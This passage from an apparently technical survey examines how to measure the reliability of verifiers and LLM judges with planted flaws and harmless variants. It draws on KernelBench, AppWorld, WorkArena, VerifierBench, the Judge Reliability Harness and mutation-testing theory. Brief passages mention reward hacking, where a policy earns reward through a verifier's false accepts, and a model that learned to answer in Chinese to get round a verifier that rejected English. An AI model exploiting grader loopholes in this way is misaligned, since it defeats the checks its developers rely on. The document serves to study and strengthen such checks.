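KernelBench is a benchmark in which language models write GPU kernels, the programs that run on graphics processors, to reproduce operations from the machine learning library PyTorch. Its verifier runs the submitted kernel and PyTorch's own version on five sets of random inputs. A submission passes if every output number $\hat f$ is close enough to PyTorch's number $f$:

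$$|\hat f - f| \le 0.01 + 0.01\,|f|.$$

*Measuring the Checker* (Du, Luu and colleagues, 2026) tested this verifier with mutants. PyTorch runs these operations through closed libraries that outsiders cannot edit, so a language model wrote a kernel for each of 188 problems, and an automatic check admitted only kernels that matched PyTorch. Fixed rules then planted 10,303 faults in them, such as removing a bounds check or storing a result with too few digits. Of these mutants, 1,594 did not compile. Another 456 were removed, as in Trivial Compiler Equivalence, because their compiled files were identical to the original's or to another mutant's.

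The researchers searched each of the remaining 8,253 mutants for what they call a kill witness, an input on which the mutant fails and the correct kernel passes. They found one for 7,384 mutants, and only these count toward the verifier's score. The other 869 may be equivalent to the correct kernel, or may contain faults that comparing outputs can't reveal, such as writing to memory that happens to be unused.

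A witness can show that a mutant is faulty even when the official inputs make it look equivalent. KernelBench draws many of its inputs from between 0 and 1. The ReLU, a common operation, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Deleting it therefore changes nothing on those inputs, however many the benchmark draws, but a single negative input is a witness that reveals the fault.

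The verifier missed 1,248 of the 7,384 witnessed faults, or 16.9 percent. The rate depended heavily on the kind of fault.

| Kind of fault | Witnessed | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, such as + changed to − | 3,349 | 8.7% |
| Indexing, such as reading the wrong row | 749 | 14.4% |
| Semantic, such as returning the last of several tied maxima | 858 | 14.9% |
| Boundary, such as skipping the last element | 1,735 | 22.9% |
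| Synchronization between parallel threads | 400 | 27.8% |
| Precision, such as storing too few digits | 271 | 78.6% |

(The six rows add up to 7,362, which is 22 short of the total; the paper does not explain the gap.) Many precision faults go undetected because the errors they cause fall within the tolerance. An extreme case is a kernel for softmax, which turns a list of numbers into positive numbers that add up to 1. In one problem the list has 393,216 entries, so the average output is about 0.0000025. The tolerance is at least 0.01, about four thousand times larger, so a kernel that returns only zeros passes.

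Harsher inputs might expose these flaws, but they can also make the verifier reject correct kernels. Computers store these numbers with about seven significant digits, so the order of additions affects the result. For example, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Two correct kernels that add in different orders can therefore disagree. The disagreement is worst when large positive and negative numbers cancel, because the rounding errors grow with the numbers while the total and the tolerance stay small. On a sum of 4,096 numbers of mixed sign, scaling the inputs by 300 pushed a correct kernel out of tolerance. Du and colleagues call the limit beyond which this happens a validity ceiling and discard any input above it.

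A test protocol without such a limit can get a high mutation score while also rejecting correct kernels. Du and colleagues rebuilt a published method that generates random inputs across six powers of ten. It detected 86.2 percent of the witnessed faults in a somewhat larger pool, but also rejected correct kernels 107 times. They made a similar mistake when they guessed at the large inputs used in another hardened version of the benchmark and got false rejections that its real settings could not have caused. No input is usable for two problems that involve whole neural networks, because PyTorch's own output at normal precision differs from the same calculation at higher precision by more than the tolerance.

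Using the witnesses to choose inputs worked better than making the inputs harsher. Two inputs per problem chosen this way detected 98.0 percent of the witnessed faults, and 94.8 percent of a half held out from the selection. The five official inputs detected 83.1 percent.

The verifier's score is uncertain because 869 mutants have no witness. It is 83.1 percent (6,136 of 7,384) if all 869 are harmless and 74.3 percent (6,136 of 8,253) if all are faulty. Further searching can shrink this group, as it did when inputs written by a language model provided witnesses for 431 mutants that had survived every earlier input. Without that search, the group would have numbered about 1,300, including those 431 real faults.

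Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *DatalogBench*, left harmless mutants in the denominator. Their benchmark has models write programs in Datalog, a logic programming language, and grades them by running them on hidden inputs. Those inputs caught 1,440 of 1,521 mutants from three operators (94.7 percent) and 693 of 800 from five others (86.6 percent). The totals include equivalent and unresolved mutants, so the true rates can only be the same or higher. Leaving these mutants in is the safer choice for designers reporting on their own benchmark.

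The witness method suits graders of code and mathematics, where a failing input or a substituted value can prove a response wrong. In prose, a concrete consequence can sometimes do the same, as the example of cold water did for the false claim about vapor pressure. If flaws counted as real only when a second grader rejected the response, any flaw that both graders missed would be left out of the denominator, and the score would be most inflated where the graders tend to miss the same flaws.

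### Checking what the response changed

Some responses are actions. In AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated everyday apps, a language model agent sends payments or edits playlists. In WorkArena, agents fill in forms and order items in ServiceNow, a commercial system for office work. A verifier then inspects the stored data to decide whether the agent completed the task. Because the database records what the agent did, a second inspection of it can serve as the oracle.

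In *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, Abrich (2026) audited both verifiers by making one hand edit at a time to the benchmarks' reference solutions, such as dropping the last action, changing a value or adding something nobody had requested. Each edited solution ran from a clean start, and a separate check examined the result before the verifier graded it. In AppWorld, the check compared the number of changes recorded in each database table with the number from a correct run. In WorkArena's test of extra form fields, it read back the saved record. A pass from the verifier counted as a confirmed false accept only if the check showed the wrong effect.

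| Planted edit | Benchmark | Runs | Rejected | Confirmed false accepts | Other passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing or wrong work | AppWorld | 168 | 168 | 0 | 0 |
| Missing or wrong work | WorkArena | 93 | 84 | 0 | 9 harmless |
| Unrequested change | AppWorld | 48 | 9 | 6 | 33 undetermined |
| Unrequested change | WorkArena | 36 | 0 | 36 | 0 |

The nine harmless passes are clear examples of equivalent mutants. In each, the edit left out a form field, but the form's default already had the requested value, so the saved record was correct. All nine came from one edit, which the audit applied in 11 graded runs. If the harmless omissions counted as misses, the verifier would seem to have caught only 2 of 11, or 18 percent, although it caught both of the others.

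Both verifiers caught every real omission and every wrong value, and all the confirmed false accepts involved unrequested changes. The verifiers were therefore good at checking a task's postcondition, which says what must be true afterwards, but poor at checking its frame condition, which says what must stay the same.

In one AppWorld task, an agent has to request money from coworkers who have not paid their share of a dinner. The correct run sends three requests. Repeating the last one bills a coworker twice, but the tests still pass because they index new requests by receiver, so the duplicate and the original are treated as one. Another task's tests accepted the same song twice in a queue. Abrich added one assertion to each task's tests to count the new records, and the tests then rejected all six duplicates and still passed the six correct runs. Agents do make this mistake. In AppWorld's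 published baseline runs, 29 of the 249 runs that created a payment request sent the same request twice, though all 29 failed, some for other reasons.

WorkArena uses a script in the web page to catch unrequested changes. The script raises a flag when an agent alters a field outside the task, but submitting the form loads a new page, which normally erases the flag before the verifier reads it. All 36 runs with an extra field passed when the verifier ran once, after submission. When Abrich ran it after every entry, it caught all 12 runs that filled the extra field first and all four that filled a drop-down menu last. It missed all eight that filled a text field or a link to another record last, probably because browsers report a change to such a field only when the user moves to another one, and here the next click was the submit button.

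The contrast between omissions and additions calls for caution because Abrich designed the edits after reading the verifiers' source code, so the results partly reflect where Abrich looked. Also, only 36 of 84 planned WorkArena pairs (an edited run with its matching correct run) produced usable evidence, and they covered two of the four kinds of form. However, Abrich mentions a separate audit of three agent benchmarks by a researcher named Sun. The benchmarks' evaluators rejected 100 of 110 harmful changes to the final data, and all ten they missed were unrequested changes.

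An end-state check is also software and can be wrong. In nine runs of an earlier version of the audit, Abrich's code accidentally overwrote the serial number that the verifier expected, and Abrich counted all nine as confirmed false accepts. Nothing in the procedure flagged the error, and Abrich found it later by reading the code.

### The denominator for the repeated writes

The 48 AppWorld runs with a repeated action show how much a score can depend on undetermined cases. The tests rejected nine runs and accepted 39. Six of the accepted runs were confirmed false accepts, which left a duplicate payment request or song in the database. In the other 33, the repetition added nothing to the change counts, typically because the agent liked a song the user already liked or moved a file that had already moved. These repetitions look harmless, but the check counted changes without comparing the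 stored values, so Abrich left them unconfirmed.

If all 33 were harmless, the denominator would be 9 + 6 = 15 and the score 9/15, or 60 percent. If all 33 were real faults, the denominator would be 48 and the score 9/48, or 19 percent. In general, with *K* kills, *S* confirmed misses and *U* undetermined survivors, the score lies in the range

$$\frac{K}{K+S+U} \;\le\; MS \;\le\; \frac{K}{K+S}.$$

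The 60 percent figure is much closer to the truth here, because a repetition that changed the data should have raised the counts. But reporting only that figure would mean assuming the answer for 33 of the 48 cases. Reporting both ends of the range takes no extra work and shows the reader where more checking would help most. Comparing the stored values for those 33 runs would narrow the range more than adding any number of new mutants.

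The score would be uncertain even if the denominator were settled. The 48 runs came from 16 task templates with three variants each, and all three variants of a template had the same outcome. The evidence therefore amounts to three templates where the repetition was rejected, two where it was accepted and 11 where the outcome was undetermined. For three out of five, the Wilson interval runs from 23 to 88 percent, and that assumes a random sample, which Abrich did not draw.

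Pooling different kinds of edit would hide the problem. Adding the 168 omissions and wrong values that AppWorld's tests rejected would raise the verifier's score to 177 kills out of 183 confirmed faults, or 97 percent, even though it missed two in five of the confirmed duplicates.

### Flaws that a string comparison can verify

An essay can't be tested by running it on inputs or inspecting a database afterward, but an experimenter can still plant flaws by a fixed rule that is easy to check. A program might change the first number in a response, swap one name for another, or insert a "not". The experimenter then knows exactly what the mutated response should look like and can compare it with the reference character by character.

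Ballı (2026), in *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora*, connects this to metamorphic testing, which software testers use when they have no oracle for checking whether an output is correct. They check a relation that should hold between two outputs. For example, a program that computes sines should return the same value for 30 degrees as for 150, and a tester can check this without knowing either sine. For a planted flaw, the relation is that the mutated response equals the reference with the rule applied.

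In a small demonstration, Ballı ran a program meant to change the first numeral in each of 50 Turkish sentences. In 20 of them, chosen at random, the program silently skipped the change. Comparing each result with its original identified all 20 failures and all 30 real changes, without a language model or human reader.

The perfect result was guaranteed, though, because the only failure Ballı planted was an unchanged sentence, which a check for changes always detects. A sentence that lost its second half would pass that check because it differs from the original. Catching that error requires the stronger comparison, in which the experimenter reapplies the rule to the reference and checks that the result matches the mutated response exactly.

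Neither comparison shows that the change does harm. Changing 90 °C to 88 °C passes both and may leave the response as good as before. The experimenter has to write the rule so that its changes do harm, for instance by altering only numbers that the task requires to be exact. Such rules also produce a narrow and sometimes unnatural range of mistakes, as Ballı acknowledges.

Kill witnesses and end-state checks avoid this weakness because they establish that the flaw does harm. They are the better choice when a response can be run or leaves a record. For free prose, the practical options are to plant flaws with a fixed rule, which guarantees that the intended change is there, or with a language model, which can plant subtler flaws but without that guarantee. Yang and colleagues used a language model and had another one confirm each flaw. Ballı mainly studies a corpus that was built with a language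 model and whose flaws were not confirmed.

### A 32-point effect from unfinished answers

Ballı set out to measure the biases of LLM judges in Turkish and English. For the Turkish half, a language model read a short encyclopedia passage and wrote two answers to a question about it, one faithful to the passage and one that contradicted it. The judges had to choose the faithful answer. The English pairs came from HaluEval, an established benchmark.

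One judge, GLM-5.2, seemed to do much worse in Turkish. Its accuracy was 64 percent on 500 pairs written by DeepSeek's model, against 96 percent in English, a gap of 32 points. On the same Turkish pairs, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 99 percent and DeepSeek V4 Flash 85. (Ballı's method section defines the "selection" score as agreement between two ways of labeling a pair, while the results treat it as accuracy. The fault described below would have damaged either measure.)

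The gap first appeared in a sample of 50 pairs, at 54 percent. It remained with ten times as many pairs, which narrowed the confidence interval to between 60 and 68 percent. Ballı found a plausible cause in GLM's published training data, which was mostly Chinese and English. Ballı ruled out word splitting because GLM split Turkish words into fewer pieces than the other judges did. In a controlled comparison on 200 items, Ballı then had Gemini write the Turkish answers instead of DeepSeek. GLM scored 61 percent on DeepSeek's pairs and 100 percent on Gemini's. This looked like a real interaction between the model that wrote the answers and the model that judged them, and Ballı made it the central result.

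Ballı then read about twenty of DeepSeek's wrong answers. None was complete, and most broke off after an opening phrase, such as the Turkish for "Of course", and a few words or letters. In the reported breakdown, 81.0 percent began with such a phrase, 12.2 percent were exact copies of the correct answer, and 6.8 percent were other fragments. Those shares correspond to 405, 61 and 34 items out of 500, so they presumably describe the whole set, not just the twenty.

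The cause was a limit of five tokens (pieces of words) that the program calling the models applied to both judging and writing. This was enough for a judge to answer "A" or "B" but cut off everything DeepSeek wrote. The calls to Gemini used separate code without that limit. The supposedly faithful answers in the DeepSeek set averaged only 2.1 words, so the limit had evidently cut them short too, and the judges were often choosing between two fragments. Ballı raised the limit to 300 tokens for writing and told the model to omit opening phrases. The share of valid wrong answers rose from 0 to 98.8 percent, GLM's score on DeepSeek's pairs rose from 61 to 100 percent, and the effect disappeared.

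The exact copies were equivalent mutants, so judges could only guess on them. Most of the rest were harmless in another sense, since a response that stops after "Of course" makes no false claim for a judge to detect. Ballı's statistical checks could not reveal this because they all examined the judges' choices, which were perfectly stable. A mutation score computed from these items would also have been stable, but it would have counted the grader as missing flaws that were not there.

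While looking for a cause, Ballı noticed that DeepSeek's answers averaged about two words and Gemini's about 45. This was a clue, but Ballı took it as part of the explanation, on the theory that very short answers are hardest for the judge with the weakest Turkish. A panel of judges would have hidden the problem further, because a majority vote of the three chose correctly 96 percent of the time on the same broken items.

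The truncation also distorted the measurement of a real bias. Ballı measured how often each judge preferred an answer with a bullet point in front to the same answer without one. The Turkish and English sets both consisted of answers about two words long, and their similar results had suggested that the preference did not depend on language. On longer answers, the preferences changed in strength, and DeepSeek switched from favoring plain text to favoring the bullet.

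Ballı recommends reading 15 to 20 raw items from every combination of model, language and prompt before computing any statistic, and reporting the average length of the items along with the share that are copies or fragments. The number comes from a short calculation. If a share *p* of the items is defective, the number *n* that a reader must sample to see at least one defect with probability *C* is

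$$n \ge \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

To be 99 percent sure of seeing at least one defective item, a reader needs to check 13 items if 30 percent are defective, 21 if 20 percent are, and 44 if 10 percent are. Twenty items would almost certainly expose a fault like Ballı's, which affected every item, but they are less likely to expose occasional harmless flaws. If 5 percent of the planted flaws are harmless, a reader of twenty items has a 36 percent chance of seeing none, and needs 90 items to be 99 percent sure of seeing one. Reading every flaw that the grader appears to have missed is a better use of the same effort, because the harmless ones are concentrated there.

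## Harmless changes as a check on wrong rejections

A grader that rejects everything catches every planted flaw, so its mutation score is 100 percent if the experimenter counts only rejections. Software testing rules this out, because a test that always fails gives the same result on the original program as on the mutant and therefore kills no mutants.

The kill rules for graders use the reference response as a control, which provides a similar safeguard. But a test suite checks one program, while a grader has to judge whatever the policy writes. Most tasks have many good responses, so a grader that accepts the reference may still reject all the others.

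### One good answer among many

A verifier that accepts only character-by-character matches to the reference will accept the reference and reject every mutated response, so it gets a perfect mutation score even with the control in place.

| Grader | Reference response | Mutated responses | Other good responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects everything | rejected | all rejected | all rejected |
| Accepts only the reference | accepted | all rejected | all rejected |
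| Accepts everything | accepted | all accepted | all accepted |
| Ideal | accepted | all rejected | all accepted |

Only the last column separates the exact matcher from the ideal grader.

Milder versions occur in practice. In one problem from *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025), a rule-based checker rejected the correct answer 0.028672 because it expected the equal fraction 448/15625. On 500 mathematics items, this checker accepted no wrong answers but rejected 52 correct ones, so counting only wrong acceptances would have missed all of its errors. A language model used as the verifier accepted 168 wrong answers and rejected 81 correct ones.

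Code graders also reject correct answers. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark in which models repair real bugs and a test suite grades the repair. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports an audit of the 27.6 percent of problems that models often failed. At least 59.4 percent of the audited problems had tests that reject working repairs.

### Verifiers that accept nothing

Language models often write graders that reject everything. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the instructions and environment for 222 tasks, such as handling a bank customer's request or fixing a bug, and asked them to write a verifier for each. It then ran the verifiers on 4,993 hidden test cases: 222 reference solutions, 3,427 invalid solutions, and 1,344 valid variants, which are other solutions that also meet every requirement. Of the variants, 840 changed only the presentation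 and 504 used a different implementation or sequence of actions.

Verifiers written by 19 models rejected 79 to 96 percent of the invalid solutions, depending on the model, but accepted only 21 to 70 percent of the valid ones. In separate runs with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra under four settings, between 68 and 75 of the 222 verifiers failed every test case for their task and produced more than 93 percent of all the wrong rejections.

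The agents' mistakes show why one passing example is a weak control. For a bug in Django, a web framework, an agent tested its verifier on a correct repair to one file, and the verifier accepted it. The verifier also rejected repairs to files named `__init__.py`, which the task allowed, but none of the agent's tests edited such a file. In a banking task, the verifier's list of permitted tools left out a harmless lookup of the customer's past disputes, and it rejected all nine valid solutions. The agent had never seen this verifier accept a complete solution. Yin and colleagues chose 16 verifiers for close examination in order to explain failures, so these examples do not show how common each mistake is.

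They also mutated the benchmarks' own verifiers to check whether the test cases were good enough. They made 1,410 alterations across all the tasks, and each one was exposed by at least one test case. Most of the alterations loosened a verifier, for instance by removing a check, so they mainly tested the invalid cases. Testing the valid variants in the same way would mean adding a requirement that the task does not have, which is the mistake the agents made.

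### Planting changes that should make no difference

Equivalent mutants are a nuisance in software, but they are useful for testing graders. Every rejection of a harmless change is a false reject, so planting such changes on purpose measures the false-reject rate (the share of valid variants that the grader rejects), which planted flaws cannot measure. Abrich's nine harmless omissions, which the WorkArena verifier correctly passed, were accidental tests of this kind.

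After the repair described earlier, the boiling-water rubric required "a statement that water boils when its vapor pressure equals the surrounding air pressure". Another good response might say, "Steam bubbles can grow only if the steam inside them pushes outward as hard as the air pushes in. Mountain air pushes less, so the bubbles grow at a lower temperature, about 90 °C at 3,000 meters." This explains the same physics, but a judge that applies the item literally would withhold the point because the response doesn't use the words "vapor pressure". The new wording caught the planted flaw, but it may also have made the rubric reject good answers, and testing more planted flaws would not reveal that.

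The idea has a precedent in metamorphic testing, which Ballı drew on to verify planted flaws. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) introduced the method with several examples, including a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a network. In a large network, it is hard to confirm that a path is the shortest. But if every link works in both directions, the shortest distance from *x* to *y* must equal the shortest distance from *y* to *x*, so a tester can swap the endpoints and run the program again. If the two distances differ, the program is wrong, but it may still be wrong if they match.

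For a grader, the relation is that a harmless change should not change the score. An experimenter can check this without knowing the correct score, which helps when the reference's quality is uncertain. But a grader that rejects everything satisfies the relation, and so does one that accepts everything. To measure false rejects, the experimenter needs a reference known to be good and has to check that its variants pass, not just that their scores match.

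Noise also causes some false rejects, so unchanged copies of the reference are as useful a control here as they are for planted flaws. If the grader rejects 5 percent of the unchanged copies and 20 percent of the reworded ones, the rewording accounts for about 15 percentage points of the rejection rate.

### The Judge Reliability Harness

*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source tool from RAND, a research organization, that makes two kinds of edits to responses. The first kind keeps the meaning but changes the layout (blank lines, extra spaces or indentation), wording or length. The second kind, called a label flip, rewrites the response so that it clearly breaks the rubric. The tool also submits unchanged duplicates.

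The four judges tested were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. Three of the benchmarks consist of written responses. PERSUADE contains student essays scored from 1 to 6, while in HarmBench and FORTRESS the judge decides whether a model's response is harmful or helps with misuse. A language model made the edits, another checked them, and people reviewed the results. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that matched the expected one, averaged over the four judges. The layout row averages three separate tests.

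| Edit | PERSUADE | HarmBench | FORTRESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (same text again) | 37.5 | 68.2 | 83.3 |
| Layout | 42.5 | 55.6 | 78.3 |
| Paraphrase | 60.0 | 71.7 | 57.5 |
| Longer | 42.5 | 76.7 | 65.0 |
| Shorter | 47.5 | not reported | 72.5 |
| Label flip | not run | 63.3 | 50.0 |

The first row casts doubt on Dev and colleagues' conclusion that formatting changes disrupt judges more than wording changes. On PERSUADE the judges did slightly better after a layout change than on identical text, and on FORTRESS they did 5 points worse. Only HarmBench, with a gap of nearly 13 points, suggests a real effect. Each judge saw only about 10 to 16 items per test, so a single verdict moves its score by 6 to 10 points.

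The measure is part of the difficulty because it compares the judge's verdict with an expected label. A judge that disagreed with the label before the edit will usually fail the test afterward, even if the edit didn't affect its verdict. Comparing each verdict with the same judge's verdict on the original would isolate the effect of the edit. The label flips are easier to interpret. On FORTRESS, the judges recognized only half of the responses rewritten to break the rubric.

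The fourth benchmark, AgentHarm, has transcripts of agents responding to harmful requests. The researchers edited 16 transcripts to break the rubric and 16 to satisfy it. They replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Claude Opus 4.5 because Sonnet's scores often contradicted its reasoning.

| Judge | Violations caught | Good transcripts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14 of 16 | 1 of 16 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 14 of 16 | 1 of 16 |
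| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14 of 16 | 4 of 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11 of 16 | 1 of 16 |

Three judges tie for the most violations caught. The second column shows that Gemini reached the tie partly because it flagged more transcripts overall, whether or not they contained violations. Gemini and Opus were each right on 26 of the 32 transcripts, but they made opposite kinds of mistake. With so few transcripts, the gaps between judges could easily be due to chance.

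### Harmless for which criterion?

Ludwick and Hsiao (2026) point out in *SANE* that an edit that is harmless for one grader is often not harmless for another, so a fixed list of harmless edits can be wrong for some graders. Extra spacing doesn't affect whether a summary is faithful to its source, but it can make the summary look less professional. Additional relevant detail should lower a score for concision and may raise one for coverage. If the experimenter labels such an edit harmless, a grader that responds correctly can be recorded as making a false rejection.

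They applied the harness's seven kinds of edit to graders of faithfulness, fluency, coherence, professionalism and toxicity. A panel of three GPT-5.2 runs judged whether each edit and its expected effect on the score suited the criterion. The edits were suitable in 25 of the 35 combinations, so more than a quarter of the tests would have been invalid. Their own tool has an agent read a grader's instructions and propose edits for it. Of the 133 edits proposed, 108 suited the criterion.

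Tailored edits were harder to carry out, however. When the edit suited the criterion, the generated text made the intended change in 71 percent of cases, against 86 percent for the harness. The two tools ended with similar shares of usable cases, 57 and 61 percent, but the tailored one started with many more edits.

To check whether the tests measured anything useful, Ludwick and Hsiao ranked 11 judge models by how often they passed the faithfulness tests and compared this ranking with one based on human labels. The rank correlation was 0.85 for their tool and 0.10 for the harness. Their tool had 165 cases and the harness had 55, and more cases give a finer ranking. A language model, rather than people, decided which cases were valid, and Ludwick and Hsiao made the comparison only for faithfulness.

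### A stress test of a scientific verifier

In *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) planted both kinds of change to test a verifier for scientific software. In their tasks, an agent sees example inputs and outputs of an existing program, such as a simulator, and writes a new program that behaves the same way. The verifier runs the new program on hidden inputs and compares its outputs with the original's. Requiring identical files would reject correct programs that write their results differently, so the verifier has rules for each type of output, including a tolerance for numbers.

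The verifier rejected the first set of planted flaws, but these were conspicuous. Li, Shi and colleagues warn that such flaws can make a verifier look more reliable than it is, and they built a harder suite of 35,873 cases. Some have one number just inside or just outside the tolerance. Others contain the correct output for a different hidden input, or the output the original program gives when an old value replaces one of its inputs. These last files are well formed and consistent, but wrong. The verifier accepted all 7,065 valid cases and rejected all 28,808 invalid ones.

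This perfect result is weaker evidence than it seems. The researchers had used the same cases to set the verifier's tolerances and strengthen its checks. The valid cases also had little variety. In 6,945 of the 7,065, one number had moved by 0.5, 0.9 or 0.99 times the tolerance, with 2,315 cases for each size of change. These cases count as valid because the tolerance allows them, so accepting them confirms that the verifier applies its tolerance correctly, but not that the tolerance is right.

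The researchers then froze the verifier and tested it on 1,200 new cases from 100 other tasks. Its verdict differed from the intended one in nine cases.

| Cases | Number | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, structured data | 376 | 0 |
| Valid, 3D shapes | 24 | 6 |
| Invalid, structured data | 752 | 2 |
| Invalid, 3D shapes | 48 | 1 |

All six false rejects were meshes. Programs usually store a 3D shape as a mesh of flat triangles, and the same surface can be divided into triangles in many ways. For example, a square can be split along either diagonal. The six rejected meshes described the same shape with different triangles, but they failed a check in which the verifier samples points on the two surfaces and tests whether each surface covers the other.

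The false-reject rate was 1.5 percent across all 400 valid cases but 25 percent for 3D shapes, with a Wilson interval from 12 to 45 percent. It may be higher still for meshes that divide the same surface into different triangles. The tasks averaged four valid cases each, so the 24 meshes probably came from six tasks. If each task had one mesh with different triangles, the verifier rejected all six. An agent that wrote a correct program but divided surfaces differently would then never earn the reward on such a task.

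People also reviewed 200 of the cases without seeing the verifier's decisions. They disagreed with the intended label in four, where either a planted flaw was harmless or a change meant to be harmless introduced a flaw. Measured against the reviewers' final judgments, the verifier accepted 2 of 100 invalid cases and rejected 2 of 100 valid ones.

### Reporting both rates

Yin and colleagues' results show how much a ranking can change when the false-reject rate is considered alongside the kill rate. The two rows below describe verifiers that two models wrote for the same 222 tasks. The last column is the kill rate minus the false-reject rate, which is 100 for a perfect grader and zero for one that always rejects or always accepts. A crash or missing verdict counts as an error.

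| Model that wrote the verifiers | Invalid solutions rejected | Valid solutions not accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 95.4% | 72.6% | 22.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 86.3% | 32.3% | 54.0 |

Doubao's verifiers rank third among the 19 models by rejections alone but sixteenth by the difference, while Claude's move from eighth to second.

The difference gives both kinds of error equal weight, which may not suit every use. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026), a study of faulty verifiers, describes false accepts as more directly connected to reward hacking, in which a policy earns reward without doing the task. With equal numbers of valid and invalid solutions, Doubao's verifiers would be better only if a false accept were more than about 4.4 times as harmful as a false reject (40.3 ÷ 9.1, the gaps between the two models in the two columns).

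The total number of errors is a worse measure than either rate. Suppose a policy writes 1,000 solutions and only 100 are valid, as may happen early in training. At the rates in the table, Claude's verifiers would make about 156 errors and Doubao's about 114. A verifier that rejected everything would make only 100, although it would give the policy nothing to learn from. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) reports that a policy can learn to avoid some systematic false rejects. When a verifier rejected every answer in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese. But if a verifier rejects everything in some domain, training in that domain can only plateau.

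## Whether real wrong answers resemble planted ones

An experimenter chooses the flaws used to compute a mutation score, but in training the grader has to catch whatever flaws the policy produces. A grader that catches nine in ten planted flaws may do much worse if the policy makes other kinds of mistakes. Software testers have the same problem, since the faults a tool plants are not the bugs that programmers write. They justify mutation testing with an assumption about the kinds of mistakes programmers make.

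### The competent programmer hypothesis

Passing tests cannot in general prove a program correct, so Budd, DeMillo and colleagues (1980), in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, settled for the weaker conclusion that a program that passes suitable tests is either correct or "pathological". They considered a program not pathological if it was written by a competent programmer who understood the task well. They assumed that such a program is either correct or close to a correct one, an assumption called the competent programmer hypothesis.

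The argument built on it works by elimination. Let *f* be the function that a program *P* should compute, and let Φ be the set of programs close to *P*. The set of test inputs *D* must meet two conditions:

1. *P* gives the right output on every test, so *P*(*x*) = *f*(*x*) for every *x* in *D*.
2. Every program *Q* in Φ either behaves like *P* on all inputs or gives a different output from *P* on at least one test.

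Suppose *P* meets the first condition but is wrong on some other input. By the hypothesis, some *Q* in Φ is correct, so *Q* agrees with *P* on every test. But *Q* is correct and *P* is not, so they behave differently on some input, and the second condition then requires a test on which they differ. This is a contradiction, so *P* must be correct.

Suppose the programmer in the ticket office example had mistakenly written `age > 18`. The correct condition, `age >= 18`, is one of this program's mutants. An engineer who adds a test at age 18 to kill the mutant finds that the original program fails it, which reveals the mistake.

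The set Φ is usually too large to check, so testers use only the mutants with a single change and rely on the coupling effect to cover the rest. The hypothesis also justifies using mutants to score a test suite. If real faults are small changes to correct code, then mutants are a reasonable sample of them. Otherwise, a suite could kill every mutant and still miss most real faults.

The hypothesis covers slips by someone who understood the task. A programmer who misread it may write a program far from any correct one, and the argument does not apply to that program.

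### How far real bugs are from correct code

Gopinath, Jensen and Groce (2014), in *Mutations*, distinguish two versions of the hypothesis. In the strong version, the first draft of a whole program is close to correct, and they consider this plainly false for large programs. Mutation testing needs only the weaker version, in which each fault is a small departure from correct code.

To test the weaker version, they collected the revision histories of more than 5,000 open-source projects in C, Java, Python and Haskell. They used a trained classifier to separate bug fixes from other changes, and it was right 79 percent of the time on patches it had not seen. They measured the size of each change as the average of the number of tokens (names, numbers and operators) it added and the number it removed. An ordinary mutation replaces one token with another, so its size is 1.

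| Size of change in a bug fix | C | Java | Python | Haskell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| at most 1 token | 30% | 24% | 19% | 35% |
| at most 3 | 64% | 66% | 59% | 65% |
| at most 5 | 81% | 81% | 80% | 78% |
| at most 10 | 93% | 93% | 93% | 91% |

A typical change was small, at three to four tokens, but most mutations are smaller. These figures probably understate the difference between real bugs and mutations, because they count each edited place in a file separately and many bugs need edits in several places. Only about a quarter of the C fixes and half of the Haskell fixes were confined to one place. When the researchers sorted patches by hand instead, the average fix changed between 6.5 and 10.7 tokens, depending on the language.

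Comparing fixes by size also overstates how closely real faults resemble mutants, because a one-token fix may still match no mutation operator. Even among fixes confined to one place, about 65 percent of the changes in C, Java and Python, and 80 percent in Haskell, matched none of the standard mutation operators. Replacing one arithmetic or logical operator with another, a standard example of a mutation, accounted for less than 1 percent in every language. Gopinath and colleagues set out to extend an earlier study of 296 errors in the typesetting program TeX, which found that 21 percent were single-token mistakes.

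These results count against the hypothesis only if a planted fault has to look like a real one. *Syntactic Versus Semantic Similarity of Artificial and Real Faults* points out that research on realistic faults mostly measures surface similarity, such as the number of tokens changed, which leaves open whether the faults are suitable for assessing tests. A planted fault that looks nothing like a real bug is still useful if the tests that catch it also catch the real bug. Gopinath and colleagues accept this but consider the evidence for such a link too weak to rely on.

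### Real faults that no mutant matched

Just et al. looked for a link between mutants and real faults, using 357 faults from Java programs. When developers fix a bug, they usually add a test that exposes it. The experiment compared the test suite with and without each such test to see whether the new test killed mutants that the other tests had missed. It killed at least one for 262 of the faults (73 percent) and none for the other 95 (27 percent). An engineer who added tests only to kill mutants would have had no reason to write the tests for those 95 faults.

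The 73 percent is probably too favorable. Some of the new tests ran code that no earlier test had reached, and such a test tends to kill mutants there whether or not they resemble the bug. The score rose for 94 percent of these tests, with an average of 28 extra mutants killed. It rose for 59 percent of the 258 tests that reached no new code, with an average of two. The comparison also shows only that a test which exposes the bug kills a mutant. Another test might kill the same mutant without exposing the bug.

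The researchers examined the 95 unmatched faults by hand.

| Reason that no mutant matched | Faults |
|---|---|
| An existing mutation operator was too limited | 25 |
| A new operator could produce the fault | 7 |
| The algorithm was wrong and had to be rewritten or modified | 37 |
| No suitable operator, for other reasons | 26 |

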